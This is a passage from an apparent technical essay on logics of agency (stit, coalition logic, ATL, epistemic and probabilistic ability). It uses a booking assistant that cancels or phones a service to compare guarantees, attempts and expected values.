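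Renaming the event cannot make the assistant's choice ensure more than it does. If the assistant does not see to φ, the connecting formula implies that no event type a makes both [assistant perf a] and [a]φ true. Describing the event as "ending the booking" makes only [a]φ true, while describing it as "sending a cancellation request" makes only [assistant perf a] true. A writer who checks only one of the two conditions can therefore state a guarantee that the assistant does not provide. This is also a reason for contracts on software agents' tool calls to attach their guarantees to the calls themselves.

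The modeller chooses how specific an event type is. *Causal Agency and Responsibility* requires only that events of the type could happen more than once. Alice's shooting, her shooting David, and her shooting David with a rifle while stepping back could all be types, depending on which details matter. The paper acknowledges the worry that this gives the modeller too much freedom. For guarantees, the freedom seems harmless as long as the modeller checks both conditions, because the result then depends only on what the agent's choice leaves open.

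The list of available choices matters more. When the service is normal, its choice leaves c1 and p1 open, and the booking ends in both. So in the current model, the service performs the event of ending the booking by itself, whichever action the assistant takes. This seems wrong, since the service would not have ended the booking if nobody had contacted it. The model leaves out that possibility because it requires the assistant to cancel or phone. If we add the option of doing nothing, after which the booking stays active, the two agents perform the event together and neither performs it alone.

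Prohibiting a result-like event type can fail to prevent the result. Suppose a company wants to prevent customers from losing both the booking and the refund. It introduces the event type *lose*, which labels only the transition to c2, and forbids the assistant to perform any event of this type. The assistant then satisfies the rule whatever it does, because neither of its choices ensures that c2 follows. It can send a cancellation request during a refund fault and leave the customer with nothing, without breaking the rule.

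Applying the rule to all the agents together would forbid this outcome, but the assistant would have to know the condition of the service to know whether it was about to break the rule. If the company wants a rule that the assistant can follow without checking the service, it should require [assistant xstit](b ∨ r), which means that the assistant sees to it that the customer has a booking or a refund. In s0 the assistant can satisfy this rule by phoning but not by cancelling.

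## Being able to guarantee a result, and knowing how

The formulas so far describe what follows from an action or what an agent ensures through the choice it actually makes. Before handing over a task, a customer may also want to know which results the assistant *could* guarantee, whether or not it then chooses to do so.

An agent can guarantee φ if it has some choice after which φ is true whatever the other agents and the environment do. We expressed this for the assistant as [cancel]φ ∨ [phone]φ, but that formula lists one agent's actions by name. Other logics have an operator for being able to guarantee a result, and most of them also apply it to groups of agents.

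### Abilities of groups and single agents

*A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (Pauly, 2002) introduces coalition logic. In each state every agent picks an action, and these actions together determine the next state. A *coalition* C is any set of agents. It is *effective* for φ if its members have a combination of actions that makes φ true in the next state, whatever the other agents do. Pauly writes this as [C]φ, but we write ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xφ to avoid confusion with [a]φ.

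If we count the booking service as a second agent, three formulas show the pattern in s0:

- ⟨⟨assistant⟩⟩Xl is true, because cancelling always leaves a log entry.
- ⟨⟨assistant⟩⟩Xr is false, because there is no refund in c2 or c3 after cancelling, or in p2 after phoning.
- ⟨⟨assistant, service⟩⟩Xr is true, because cancelling while the service is normal leads to c1.

As with ending the booking, the service can guarantee the refund by itself unless the assistant also has the option of doing nothing. Getting a log entry *and* a refund always requires both agents. In general, if two coalitions with no members in common can guarantee φ and ψ respectively, together they can guarantee φ ∧ ψ.

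All the agents together can guarantee anything that is possible in the next state. So if the service's condition really depends on chance, ⟨⟨assistant, service⟩⟩Xr means only that the customer may get a refund.

Coalition logic covers what a group can enforce in one step (*A Logic of Inability*, 2026). *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) describes a logic, ATL, that covers longer periods. Its formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fφ means that the group A has a strategy that eventually makes φ true, whatever the others do. In one of the paper's examples, processors share memory, and no processor should ever be permanently blocked from a memory cell. An older temporal logic can express only that a processor will get access if all the processors cooperate, but in ATL one can require that it can get access whatever the others do.

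For a single agent, planning researchers call such a strategy a strong plan. Checking ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fφ in a finite model takes time proportional to the size of the model and the length of the formula. In the booking example, ⟨⟨assistant⟩⟩Fr is false in s0 because the assistant has no strong plan for the refund. The formula becomes true if we assume fairness.

Stit logic needs no new operator to say that an agent can guarantee a result. Let ◇φ stand for ¬□¬φ, which is true if φ is true on at least one history still possible. Then ◇[i cstit]φ is true at a moment if φ is true throughout at least one of i's choice cells. Khaitovich (2022), in *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic*, treats this combination as a single operator and gives complete axioms for it. According to one of the axioms, if an agent can guarantee φ, then it is settled that the agent can.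 So even on the histories where it phones, the assistant has the ability to guarantee the log entry.

### Red or black

Operators such as ◇ and ⟨a⟩ distribute over "or". If φ ∨ ψ is true in at least one of the relevant states, then φ is true in at least one of them or ψ is. Ability does not distribute over "or", because an action can guarantee φ ∨ ψ even when some replies lead only to φ and others only to ψ. For example, phoning guarantees a booking or a refund, but no action of the assistant's guarantees the booking, and none guarantees the refund.

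Anthony Kenny argued in the 1970s that the usual logic of possibility cannot express ability, because someone can pick a red or black card from a face-down pack without being able to pick a red one on request, or a black one. (Everyday "can" does not always work this way. "We can speak Dutch or French with each other" suggests that both languages are available.) Kenny also denied that doing something once proves the ability to do it, since a novice's first dart may hit the bullseye by luck.

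The pattern correctly implies that the novice is unable to hit the bullseye, since the novice's throw could have missed. But it also implies that an expert who hits the bullseye nine times out of ten is unable to hit it, since the expert's throws can miss too. Ability in Kenny's sense means usually succeeding when one tries, and expressing this requires probabilities.

The pattern can also attribute too much ability. The order of the cards is already fixed when the person picks one, so some choices guarantee a red card. ◇[i cstit]φ is therefore true when φ is "the card is red", even though the person cannot tell which choices those are. The formula thus matches Kenny's judgment about the phone call but not about his own card example.

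An agent has the *causal ability* to guarantee a result if one of its choices ensures it. It has the *epistemic ability* if it also knows which choice to make. Werner describes an average chess player who has a winning strategy but cannot find it, despite having full information about the position. The logics of knowledge below treat agents as knowing everything that follows from what they know, so they can explain the failure with the cards but not this one.

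### A bet on a coin

Let Kᵢφ mean that agent i knows φ. It is true at m/h if φ is true at every moment/history pair that i cannot distinguish from m/h. Horty and Pacuit (2017) argue in *Action Types in Stit Semantics* that the two natural ways of combining Kᵢ with ◇[i cstit]φ both fail to express epistemic ability.

In one example, agent j places a coin on a table, heads up or tails up, and agent i then bets on which side is up. Let W be the statement that i bets correctly.

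| History | Moment of the bet | i's bet | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | m1: coin is heads up | Heads | True |
| h2 | m1: coin is heads up | Tails | False |
| h3 | m2: coin is tails up | Heads | False |
| h4 | m2: coin is tails up | Tails | True |

Agent i knows how to win if it can see the coin, but not if the coin is hidden. A formula for epistemic ability should therefore be true in the first case and false in the second.

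The formula Kᵢ◇[i cstit]W is true in both cases. At m1, betting heads ensures W, and at m2, betting tails does. So ◇[i cstit]W is true at both moments, and i knows this even if it cannot tell which moment it is at. The formula therefore expresses knowing *that* one can win.

The formula ◇Kᵢ[i cstit]W is false in both cases, at least as Horty and Pacuit model them. They treat i's knowledge as knowledge of which moment it is at. If i sees that the coin is heads up, it can rule out h3 and h4, but it still cannot distinguish h1 from h2, because these differ only in what i does. Since W is false at m1/h2, Kᵢ[i cstit]W is false at m1/h1 as well. The same argument applies to every other history, and the formula is still false when the coin is hidden, because i then knows less.

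Part of the difficulty is the order of the quantifiers. Kᵢ◇[i cstit]W is true when every state that i considers possible has some winning choice, even if that choice differs from state to state. Knowing how requires one choice that wins in every such state. However, a choice cell in stit logic belongs to a single moment, so i has no choice that it could make at both m1 and m2. Betting heads is the cell {h1} at m1 and the cell {h3} at m2, and nothing in the model connects the two cells.

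### Action types and the kstit operator

Horty and Pacuit connect the cells by giving each one an *action type*, which works like the event types of the previous section but labels an agent's choices. Here {h1} and {h3} have the type "bet heads", and {h2} and {h4} have the type "bet tails". They then introduce an epistemic version of stit:

- [i kstit]φ is true at m/h if, at every moment that i cannot distinguish from m, φ is true on every history on which i performs the same type of action as it does at m/h.

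The formula ◇[i kstit]φ expresses epistemic ability. When the coin is visible, [i kstit]W is true at m1/h1, because m1 is the only moment to consider and betting heads wins there. When the coin is hidden, the agent must also consider m2, where betting heads loses. Betting tails loses at m1, so ◇[i kstit]W is false.

The definition must also require that the same types of action be available at any two moments an agent cannot distinguish. Otherwise [i kstit]φ could be vacuously true. If i were unable to bet heads at m2, there would be no history at m2 on which betting heads loses, and i would count as knowing how to win.

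To apply the operator to the booking example, we suppose that the service's condition is fixed before the assistant acts but that the assistant does not know it. The table lists the actions that ensure each result.

| Result | Normal | Refund fault | System down | Does the assistant know how? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry | Cancel | Cancel | Cancel | Yes, by cancelling |
| Booking or refund | Either | Phone | Either | Yes, by phoning |
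| Booking ended | Either | Cancel | Phone | No |
| Refund | Either | Neither | Phone | No |

Ending the booking has the same structure as the hidden bet. The assistant can end it in every case and knows that it can, but it doesn't know how. It must cancel during a refund fault and phone when the system is down, and it can't tell which condition holds. It would know how if it could check the service's status first. Checking would not help with the refund, because no action ensures it during a fault. If the service's condition is determined only when the assistant acts, the assistant lacks even the causal ability to end the booking.

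Research on ATL similarly handles limited information by restricting strategies. A strategy is *uniform* if it prescribes the same action in any two states that the agent cannot distinguish. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026) calls uniform strategies without memory a standard choice that is relevant to practical verification tools. An agent knows how to win only if a single uniform strategy wins from every state it considers possible. "Bet heads" is uniform, but it wins only if the coin is heads up, so an agent that cannot see the coin does not know how to win. Alur and colleagues found that checking ATL formulas is in general undecidable when players have only partial information. Leaving out memory makes the problem easier, because a finite model has only finitely many memoryless strategies to try.

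Other logicians give knowing how its own operator instead of building it out of knowledge and ability. *Uncertainty-Based Knowing How Logic* (2023) describes a family of logics that do this, on the grounds that simple combinations of the two do not give a natural notion of knowing how.

### Knowing what one is doing

*Doing without action types* (Duijf, Broersen and colleagues, 2020) defends the formula ◇Kᵢ[i cstit]φ and rejects Horty and Pacuit's model of knowledge, in which agent i can never distinguish two histories through the same moment. Such an agent knows nothing about what it is doing at that moment, but someone who is betting heads usually knows that they are. Economists distinguish knowledge before choosing (*ex ante*) from knowledge that takes one's current action into account (*ex interim*), and the paper uses Kᵢ for the latter.

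They give a general method for turning a model with action types into an ordinary epistemic stit model. The moments, histories and choices remain the same, and only the agent's knowledge changes:

- In the new model, i cannot distinguish m/h from m′/h′ exactly when it could not distinguish them in the old model *and* it performs the same type of action at both.

The formula ◇Kᵢ[i cstit]W gives the right answer whether the coin is visible or hidden. If the coin is visible, i can now tell all four histories apart. At m1/h1 it knows that it is betting heads on a coin that is heads up, so Kᵢ[i cstit]W is true there and ◇Kᵢ[i cstit]W is true at m1. If the coin is hidden, i cannot distinguish m1/h1 from m2/h3, where it also bets heads, or m1/h2 from m2/h4, where it also bets tails. Each pair contains a loss, so ◇Kᵢ[i cstit]W is false.

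The method works in general because Kᵢ[i cstit]φ in the new model and [i kstit]φ in the old model both require φ to be true on every history through an indistinguishable moment on which i performs its current type of action. Duijf and colleagues prove that the two formulas are equivalent whenever φ does not mention knowledge. They also obtain a complete logic with finitely many axioms, since Kᵢ and [i cstit] are both well understood.

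*Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types* (Broersen and Ramírez Abarca, 2018) had already applied the same kind of model to Horty and Pacuit's puzzles about obligation. In one of them, an agent can bet on a hidden coin or refrain. A correct bet pays €10, an incorrect one pays nothing, and refraining pays €5. In Horty's earlier theory, an agent ought to do whatever its best actions ensure. The best action here is to bet on whichever side is up. Since this means betting in either case, the agent knows it ought to bet, even though it could end up with nothing.

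Broersen and Ramírez Abarca keep this as an *objective* obligation and add a *subjective* one, which compares actions across all the moments that the agent cannot distinguish. Betting heads pays €10 at one moment and nothing at the other, betting tails does the reverse, and refraining pays €5 at both. No action is at least as good as another at both moments, so the agent has no subjective obligation to bet. If refraining paid €10 and the only available bet were heads, the agent would have a subjective obligation to refrain, because refraining would never pay less and could pay more. In their logic, a subjective obligation to ensure φ implies ◇Kᵢ[i cstit]φ, so no agent has a subjective obligation to ensure something it doesn't know how to ensure.

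### What remains in dispute

According to *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings* (2019), one technical problem with action types is that expressing the condition that indistinguishable moments offer the same types would require infinitely many axioms in Horty and Pacuit's logic. This objection is somewhat weaker now that Duijf and colleagues have found a single schema that holds exactly when the condition does: ◇[i kstit]φ → Kᵢ◇[i cstit]φ. The 2019 paper also objects that the kstit operator does not allow for agents who are unsure what they are doing. Models of ordinary epistemic stit can include such agents, for example an assistant that sends a command without knowing whether the command will cancel the booking or only postpone it.

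For the epistemic abilities of a single agent, then, action types do not seem to add expressive power. It is an open question whether Horty and Pacuit's models can in turn reproduce everything that epistemic stit expresses about such abilities. Types may still be useful for other purposes. *Ability and knowledge* (Kuncová, Broersen and colleagues, 2024) shows that an extended stit logic with labels is more expressive than another logic for the same two kinds of ability, based on transitions between states.

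The disagreement about what an agent chooses is harder to settle. For Horty and Pacuit, a person who bets on a hidden coin chooses the action type "bet heads", and the coin's position determines which particular action the person performs. Duijf and colleagues reply that giving two actions the same label does not explain what makes them the same kind of action. They suggest that a type is available to an agent only if the agent can knowingly perform it.

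But their method does not show that a modeller can do without the information in the labels. In the new model, i cannot distinguish m1/h1 from m2/h3 *because* both involve betting heads. A modeller who wrote this model directly, without labels, would still have to decide that the two bets are the same from i's point of view. That decision requires less than a full system of types, since the modeller need not compare actions at moments that i can tell apart. The method seems better regarded as an account of what action types are than as a way to eliminate them. This matters little for the booking assistant, because its software chooses between named commands and the names already provide the types.

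The two approaches could diverge when agents act in groups. An analysis based on types first requires an account of what the types of group action are. Stit logic already has an account of what groups ensure, and Duijf and colleagues suggest combining it with existing notions of group knowledge, but leave the details to future work.

Another difficult case is an agent that doesn't know which actions it can perform. Suppose the assistant can cancel only if the booking is still active, and it doesn't know whether the booking is active. Horty and Pacuit's condition excludes such cases. In an epistemic stit model, if the booking is active and the assistant cancels, it knows while cancelling that the booking was active and that the log will contain the request. So ◇Kᵢ[i cstit]Xl is true. But before acting, the assistant could not have promised the customer a log entry, because it didn't know whether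 it could cancel. If knowing how must support such promises, the formula is true here even though the assistant doesn't know how to guarantee the entry. Duijf and colleagues leave open whether the formula correctly expresses knowing how for such agents.

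## Guarantees that hold with a probability

Guarantees that must hold for every outcome often give people too little information to act on. If cancelling leads to a refund nine times out of ten, [cancel]r is still false, so a customer who reads only the guarantees learns nothing about the refund. Bulling and Jamroga, in *What Agents Can Probably Enforce*, consider this all-or-nothing standard appropriate for life-critical systems, security protocols and space missions. In other settings, a reasonable likelihood of success is often enough.

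In the booking example, suppose the service is normal with probability 0.90, has a refund fault with probability 0.07 and is down with probability 0.03, whatever the assistant does. The probability of each result is the sum of the probabilities of the conditions that lead to it.

| Result | Cancel | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| The log contains the request | 1 | 0 |
| The booking has ended | 0.90 + 0.07 = 0.97 | 0.90 + 0.03 = 0.93 |
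| The service has paid the refund | 0.90 | 0.90 + 0.03 = 0.93 |
| The customer has neither booking nor refund | 0.07 | 0 |

We can now compare the two actions. Cancelling is better for ending the booking, and phoning is slightly better for getting the refund.

### Seeing to it with a given chance

*Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic stit Logic* (Broersen, 2011) adds probabilities to a version of XSTIT. These probabilities represent an agent's beliefs about what the other agents, possibly including nature, are choosing at the same time. In the paper's example, an agent chooses to open a door, believing that probably nobody is holding it shut from the other side. If somebody is, the action fails.

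The new operator takes four steps to define. Let i be the agent, s the current state and h the current history.

1. B(s, i, j, K) is the chance that i assigns to agent j's making the choice K. Every choice that j has gets a chance above 0, and these chances add up to 1. An agent cannot be mistaken about its own choice, so B(s, i, i, K) = 1.
2. BX(s, i, t) is the chance of the next state t. It is the product of the chances B(s, i, j, K) for all agents j, where K is the choice by which j contributes to t.
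3. CoS(s, h, i, φ), the *chance of success*, is the sum of BX(s, i, t) over every next state t that i's choice on h leaves open and in which φ is true.
4. [i xstit≥c]φ, "i sees to it with a chance of at least c that φ in the next state", is true in s on h if CoS(s, h, i, φ) ≥ c.

If the assistant cancels, the chances of c1, c2 and c3 are 1 × 0.90, 1 × 0.07 and 1 × 0.03. The booking has ended in c1 and c2, so [assistant xstit≥0.97]¬b is true. [assistant xstit≥0.5]¬b is then true as well, since a chance of at least c is also a chance of at least k whenever k ≤ c. (Broersen's report prints this condition the wrong way round, as c ≤ k.)

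The multiplication in step 2 matters when there are more agents. Suppose the customer's bank is a third agent, which accepts the refund with chance 0.98. After a cancellation, the money arrives with chance 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.882. This figure is correct only if the bank's behaviour is unrelated to the service's. If both rely on the same payment network, they will tend to fail together, and the chance that both work is higher than the product. In ordinary stit logic, the independence of agents requires only that every combination of choices is possible. Here independence also fixes how likely each combination is, which is a much stronger assumption.

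Ordinary stit is the case c = 1. If i's choice ensures φ, then φ is true in every next state the choice leaves open, so the chance of success is 1. If the choice leaves open even one state in which φ is false, that state has a positive chance, because step 1 requires every available choice to have a chance above 0, and so the chance of success is below 1. Without that requirement, an agent could be certain of a result that its choice does not ensure.

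Guarantees with a chance below 1 are harder to combine. After the action phone, the booking is still active with chance 0.07 and the customer has the refund with chance 0.93, but never both, so multiplying the two chances would give the wrong chance of both. *Strategic Coalitions in Stochastic Games* (Naumov and Ros, 2021) makes the same point with a coin toss and shows that adding up the chances of failure is safe. If φ has a chance of at least p and ψ has a chance of at least q, then φ ∧ ψ has a chance of at least p + q − 1. This bound falls quickly with more requirements. If ten requirements each hold with chance 0.97, the guaranteed chance that they all hold together is only 0.70.

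Probabilities also help with Streit's case of Alice and Bob, who both shot bullets at a victim although each could have loaded a blank. If one bullet kills with probability 0.5 and two always kill, each could have reduced the probability of death from 1 to 0.5 by loading a blank, given that the other fired a bullet.

### Attempts

Broersen uses the chance of success to define an *attempt*. [i xatt]φ, "i attempts φ", is true if:

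- none of i's other choices has a higher chance of resulting in φ, and
- at least one of them has a lower chance.

So cancelling is the attempt to end the booking, and phoning is the attempt to get the refund. An attempt can fail, as when the assistant phones during a refund fault. Phoning is also the attempt to end the booking *with* a refund, since it achieves both with probability 0.93, compared with 0.90 for cancelling. An agent can therefore attempt φ ∧ ψ without attempting φ.

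The second condition, which Broersen calls the side condition, plays the same role as avoidability in the deliberative stit. Without it, an agent whose choices made no difference to φ would attempt both φ and ¬φ whatever it did. The condition prevents any choice from being an attempt at both, because the choice with the highest chance of φ has the lowest chance of ¬φ. The definition also implies that an agent attempts whatever it deliberatively sees to.

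Broersen compares choices instead of requiring a minimum chance of success because of cases like lottery tickets. Buying a ticket is an attempt to win the jackpot even though the chance is tiny, since someone who doesn't buy one has no chance at all. But if the buyer could have bought two tickets, which would have a higher chance of winning, then by this definition buying only one is not an attempt to win, which seems wrong. The definition fits "doing the most one can to win" better than "trying to win".

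It also counts some actions as attempts that nobody would call trying. Cancelling has a 0.07 chance of leaving the customer with neither the booking nor the refund, and phoning has none. An assistant that cancels therefore "attempts" to leave the customer with nothing, even if it only wanted to end the booking. A similar problem arises in Broersen's *A stit Logic Analysis of Morally Lucky and Legally Lucky Action Outcomes*, where a drunk man drives home. The model includes a third option with an even higher chance of hitting somebody, so that driving home does not count as an attempt to hit somebody. Whether an action counts as an attempt thus depends on which worse options the modeller lists.

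An attempt is also a weak requirement for a specification, because the best available choice may still be a poor one. *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments* notes that if we rank actions only against each other, a lottery ticket is an excellent instrument for winning the lottery, since there is no other. It suggests adding a threshold. A specification could similarly require both that the assistant attempts to get the refund and that the chance of success is at least 0.9. This form of requirement also suits contracts for language-model agents.

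### Expected values in place of truth values

Dijkstra's weakest preconditions need a similar change to handle programs that make random choices. In the 1980s, Dexter Kozen replaced conditions, which are true or false in each state, with functions that assign a number to each state. Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan later named these functions *expectations*, according to *Relatively Complete Verification of Probabilistic Programs* (2020). The *weakest preexpectation* wp(S, f) gives, for each starting state, the expected value of f after running S. For example, f could be the amount of money refunded.

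To express an ordinary condition A, let 1(A) be the function that is 1 where A is true and 0 elsewhere. As *Reasoning about Recursive Probabilistic Programs* (2016) explains, wp(S, 1(A)) is the chance that S finishes with A true, while the liberal version, wlp, also includes the chance that S never finishes. For a sequence, wp(S; T, f) = wp(S, wp(T, f)), so one calculates backwards from the end. The value of a random choice between two programs is the average of their values, weighted by the chance of choosing each.

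We can use this to answer a question left open by the derivation in dynamic logic, which showed that cancelling and then phoning if the booking is still active guarantees no more than cancelling alone. Does the phone call make a refund more likely? Assume that the service's condition at each step has the same three chances, whatever it was before. The calculation is:

1. After cancelling, the assistant phones only in c3, where the call brings a refund with chance 0.93. In c1 the customer already has the refund, and in c2 there is nothing left to phone about. So the values of c1, c2 and c3 are 1, 0 and 0.93.
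2. The weighted average is 0.90 × 1 + 0.07 × 0 + 0.03 × 0.93 = 0.9279.

The call therefore raises the chance of a refund from 0.90 to about 0.928. Phoning straight away still gives a slightly higher chance, 0.93, because it avoids the risk of ending the booking without a refund.

If a program leaves a choice open, its value depends on who makes the choice. *J-P* (2024) defines a demonic version of wp, which takes the smaller of the two values, and an angelic version, which takes the larger. A customer who doesn't know whether the assistant will cancel or phone can count on a refund with probability at least 0.90, while an assistant that chooses the action more likely to get the refund can achieve 0.93. Unlike the diamond operator of dynamic logic, the angelic version separates the assistant's choice from the service's condition by averaging over the condition and maximizing only over the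 actions.

Repeating an action can also raise the chance of success. Suppose the assistant phones until the booking ends, and let x be the chance that this produces a refund. Each call succeeds with chance 0.93 and otherwise changes nothing, so x = 0.93 + 0.07x. This gives x = 1, even though an endless series of faults remains possible. Probabilities also support guarantees about deadlines, which a strong cyclic plan does not. For example, the chance that three calls in a row fail is 0.07³, or about 0.0003.

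Both results assume that earlier faults do not make later ones more likely. Suppose instead that 0.01 of the 0.07 chance of failure comes from customers whose card has expired. The chance of a refund on the first call is still 0.93, but the chance of eventually getting one never exceeds 0.99, however often the assistant phones.

A specification may also set targets for several results at once. *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (Verscht, Mertens and colleagues, 2026) extends wp to calculate which combinations of expected values a program can achieve. Suppose the assistant may act only once, and must have at least a 0.95 chance of ending the booking and at least a 0.91 chance of getting the refund. Cancelling misses the refund target, and phoning misses the booking target. An assistant that tosses a fair coin to choose between them meets both, with chances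 of 0.95 and 0.915. The customer should know that this guarantee holds only before the toss. If the coin selects cancelling, the chance of a refund is 0.90.

### When the probabilities are not known

People usually estimate chances such as 0.90 from records, so they seldom know them exactly. If we know only that the chance of the normal condition is between 0.85 and 0.93, the refund guarantee for cancel is 0.85, the highest figure that is correct for every value in that range.

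*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys models that work this way. A *Markov decision process* gives the probability of each next state for each state and action. A *robust* Markov decision process replaces these exact probabilities with a set of possible ones, and in an *interval* model each probability has a lower and an upper bound. This can be seen as a game in which the agent chooses actions and an opponent called nature chooses the probabilities that are worst for the agent. According to *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026), the verification tools PRISM and Storm can efficiently compute the best policy against such an opponent in finite interval models.

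The range for the normal condition does not by itself give a better guarantee for phone, since the service might have a refund fault whenever it is not normal. Suppose we also know that the chance of a refund fault is between 0.04 and 0.10 and the chance that the system is down is between 0.01 and 0.05. Phoning brings a refund in the normal and down conditions, whose lower bounds add up to 0.86. But if both were at their lower bounds, the chance of a fault would have to be 0.14, which is above its upper bound of 0.10. The guarantee for phone is therefore 1 − 0.10 = 0.90.

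The chance of a refund is now between 0.85 and 0.93 for cancel and between 0.90 and 0.96 for phone. Although these ranges overlap, phoning is always better, because both actions depend on the same service. The difference is exactly the chance that the system is down, which is at least 0.01. A set of probabilities is *rectangular* if the probabilities for each state, or for each state and action, can vary independently of the others. Rectangular models are easier to compute with, and ignoring a dependency to get one is safe because it can only lower the guarantee. But it can hide that one action is better than another.

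Ranges estimated from data are themselves uncertain. Getting a range as narrow as 0.85 to 0.93 with 95% confidence takes a little over 200 past requests. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) includes an exercise on the result that a worst-case guarantee is correct with at least the probability that the ranges contain the true values. If they do, the true values cannot be worse than the worst case. The full guarantee therefore has two parts, a refund chance of at least 0.85 and 95% confidence in that figure.

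One could instead average over the range, which might give 0.89. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes agents that average where they can assign probabilities and assume the worst where they cannot. An average is reasonable for choosing bets, but it is not a guarantee, because the true chance may be only 0.85.

### What normally follows

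Sometimes the probabilities are unknown, but people still know what normally happens. *Defeasible Modalities* (Britz and Varzinczak, 2013) adds an ordering of states to the model, from more normal to less normal. Its operator, which we write as [a]ₙφ, is true in a state if φ is true in the most normal outcomes of a there. If c1 is more normal than c2 and c3, then [cancel]ₙr is true even though [cancel]r is false.

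In their example, somebody flips a light switch in a dark room and the light does not come on. The bulb may already have blown, in which case the starting state was abnormal, or flipping the switch may have caused an overload, in which case the action had an abnormal outcome. The operator [a]ₙ is for the second case, since it compares only the outcomes possible from the current state. If the booking service already has a refund fault and we include the fault in the state, cancelling can lead only to c2, so [cancel]ₙr is false.

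If [a]ₙφ and [a]ₙψ are true, so is [a]ₙ(φ ∧ ψ), because both concern the same most normal outcomes. When two guarantees each hold with a probability below 1, the probability that both hold can be lower. But the operator [a]ₙ does not express how often the normal outcome occurs or what happens otherwise.

Naumov and Ros study a combination of the two approaches. Their formula means that a group can act so that nothing fails with a probability of at least p, and φ is true if nothing fails. If refund faults and outages both count as failures, cancelling gets the refund with p = 0.90. If only outages count, cancelling ends the booking with p = 0.97 but does not guarantee the refund. Naumov and Ros found a complete set of axioms for this version, but think a simple one is unlikely when φ itself has a probability. The formula does not cover what is true after a failure, so it gives the log entry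 a probability of only 0.90 or 0.97, even though cancelling always leaves one.

*A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments* uses an agent's expectations instead of normality. Its models mark the next moments that an agent expects. An action is an instrument for φ if it has led to φ at least once before and the agent expects it to do so again. Whenever an agent expects some next moment, the logic requires that one the agent does not expect is also possible, so an expectation can always turn out to be wrong.

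### When the agent may be unable to act

All the figures so far assume that the assistant does send the request or make the call. In *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, Pollock (2002) objects to the same assumption in decision theory, which ranks actions by the expected value of their outcomes. Suppose you would rather see a film than stay at home with a book, but you can get to the cinema only by bus and there is a 50% chance of a bus strike. The chance of a strike should affect your decision, but it does not affect the expected value of going to the film, which covers only what happens if you go.

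An obvious remedy is to evaluate *trying* to act. Suppose somebody offers you $10 for moving your left index finger or $100 for moving your right one, which may be paralysed. Trying to move the right one is better if the chance of success is above 0.1. But Pollock argues that people cannot always try, either. If you believe that a wooden block has burned to ashes, you cannot even try to paint it red, and this is so even if your belief is false. He therefore proposes to evaluate an action A by:

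P(can try A) × (EV(try A) − EV(do nothing, given that one can try A))

P is a probability and EV is an expected value. Ranking actions this way is equivalent to ranking policies of the form "try to do A if you can".

This can reverse the ranking of the assistant's actions. Suppose it can always send a cancellation request, but has access to a phone line only 90% of the time. Phoning when possible and otherwise doing nothing then produces a refund with probability 0.90 × 0.93 = 0.837, compared with 0.90 for cancelling. Phoning when possible and otherwise cancelling is better than both, with probability 0.837 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.927.

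Broersen's logic avoids part of the problem by separating choices from their results. An agent that pushes a door has made its choice even if the door stays shut. If the assistant has no phone line, phoning is not one of its choices in that state. But the figure of 0.93 then applies only to states in which the assistant can phone, so a customer who relies on it in advance also needs to know how likely the assistant is to be in such a state. *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments* has separate formulas for saying that φ *would* follow if the agent acted, that the agent *could* act with that result, and that it *will*.

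### Whose probabilities they are

In Broersen's logic, the chances are the agent's own beliefs. Suppose the assistant wrongly believes the service has a 0.999 chance of being normal. It then sees to the refund with a chance of at least 0.999 by cancelling, even though one request in ten produces no refund. Its beliefs also determine what it attempts. If it thinks outages are more common than refund faults, phoning is its attempt to end the booking. This is suitable for judging responsibility, where it matters what the agent thought it was doing, but not for telling the customer how likely the refund really is.

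*Time, Chance, and Action* (2013) presents a logic of objective chance for that purpose. According to the paper, philosophers generally agree that agents have subjective beliefs about objective chances, but disagree about how the two should be related. On this view, 0.90 is a claim about the service, and the assistant's belief can be right or wrong.

When nothing is known about how others will behave, the modeller can treat all their possible responses as equally likely. *What Agents Can Probably Enforce* describes this assumption as too strong in many cases and lets the modeller supply a prediction instead, for example from statistics. In the booking example, treating the three conditions as equally likely would give a refund chance of 1/3 for cancel and 2/3 for phone. If we divided refund faults into two kinds and treated the resulting four conditions as equally likely, the chances would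 fall to 1/4 and 1/2, even though the service had not changed.

A single missing refund refutes the claim that cancelling always produces a refund, but it is compatible with the claim that cancelling produces one with probability 0.90. If that probability is right and the requests are independent, six or more refunds out of twenty would be missing only about 1% of the time, so such a result would be strong evidence against the figure. But if the assistant sent all twenty requests during one long outage, they were not independent, and 0.90 could still be right as a long-run average.

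A failed prediction also does not show that the assistant chose badly. In his work on moral luck, Broersen compares two cases in which a man drives home after ten beers. In one the police stop him, and in the other he kills somebody crossing the road. Broersen argues that the two are morally equal because the driver made the same choice and took the same risk. He holds that the law has other reasons for treating them differently. Likewise, an assistant that phones during a refund fault has made the best choice for getting the refund, given what it knew.

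Failures are hardest to learn from when the agent gave them probability zero, because the usual rule for updating probabilities would then require dividing by zero. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) therefore takes conditional probabilities as basic, so that agents can revise even beliefs they were certain of. But this helps only if the model includes the event. If the model leaves out a cancellation fee, for example, revising the three chances cannot account for it.

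## Loose specifications and proofs about trained networks

A *learned agent* is hard to describe in the ways used so far, because its behaviour comes from training and nobody wrote it out as rules. One might therefore argue that formal specifications are useless for such agents:

1. A specification can use only what the description of the agent fixes.
2. The description of a learned agent consists of its training goal, its instructions and its interface, and these leave its behaviour open.
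3. Nothing useful follows from a description that leaves the agent's behaviour open.
4. So no useful specification of a learned agent is possible.

Step 3 is false, and steps 1 and 2 cannot both be true of the same description.

### Guarantees that hold for every permitted behaviour

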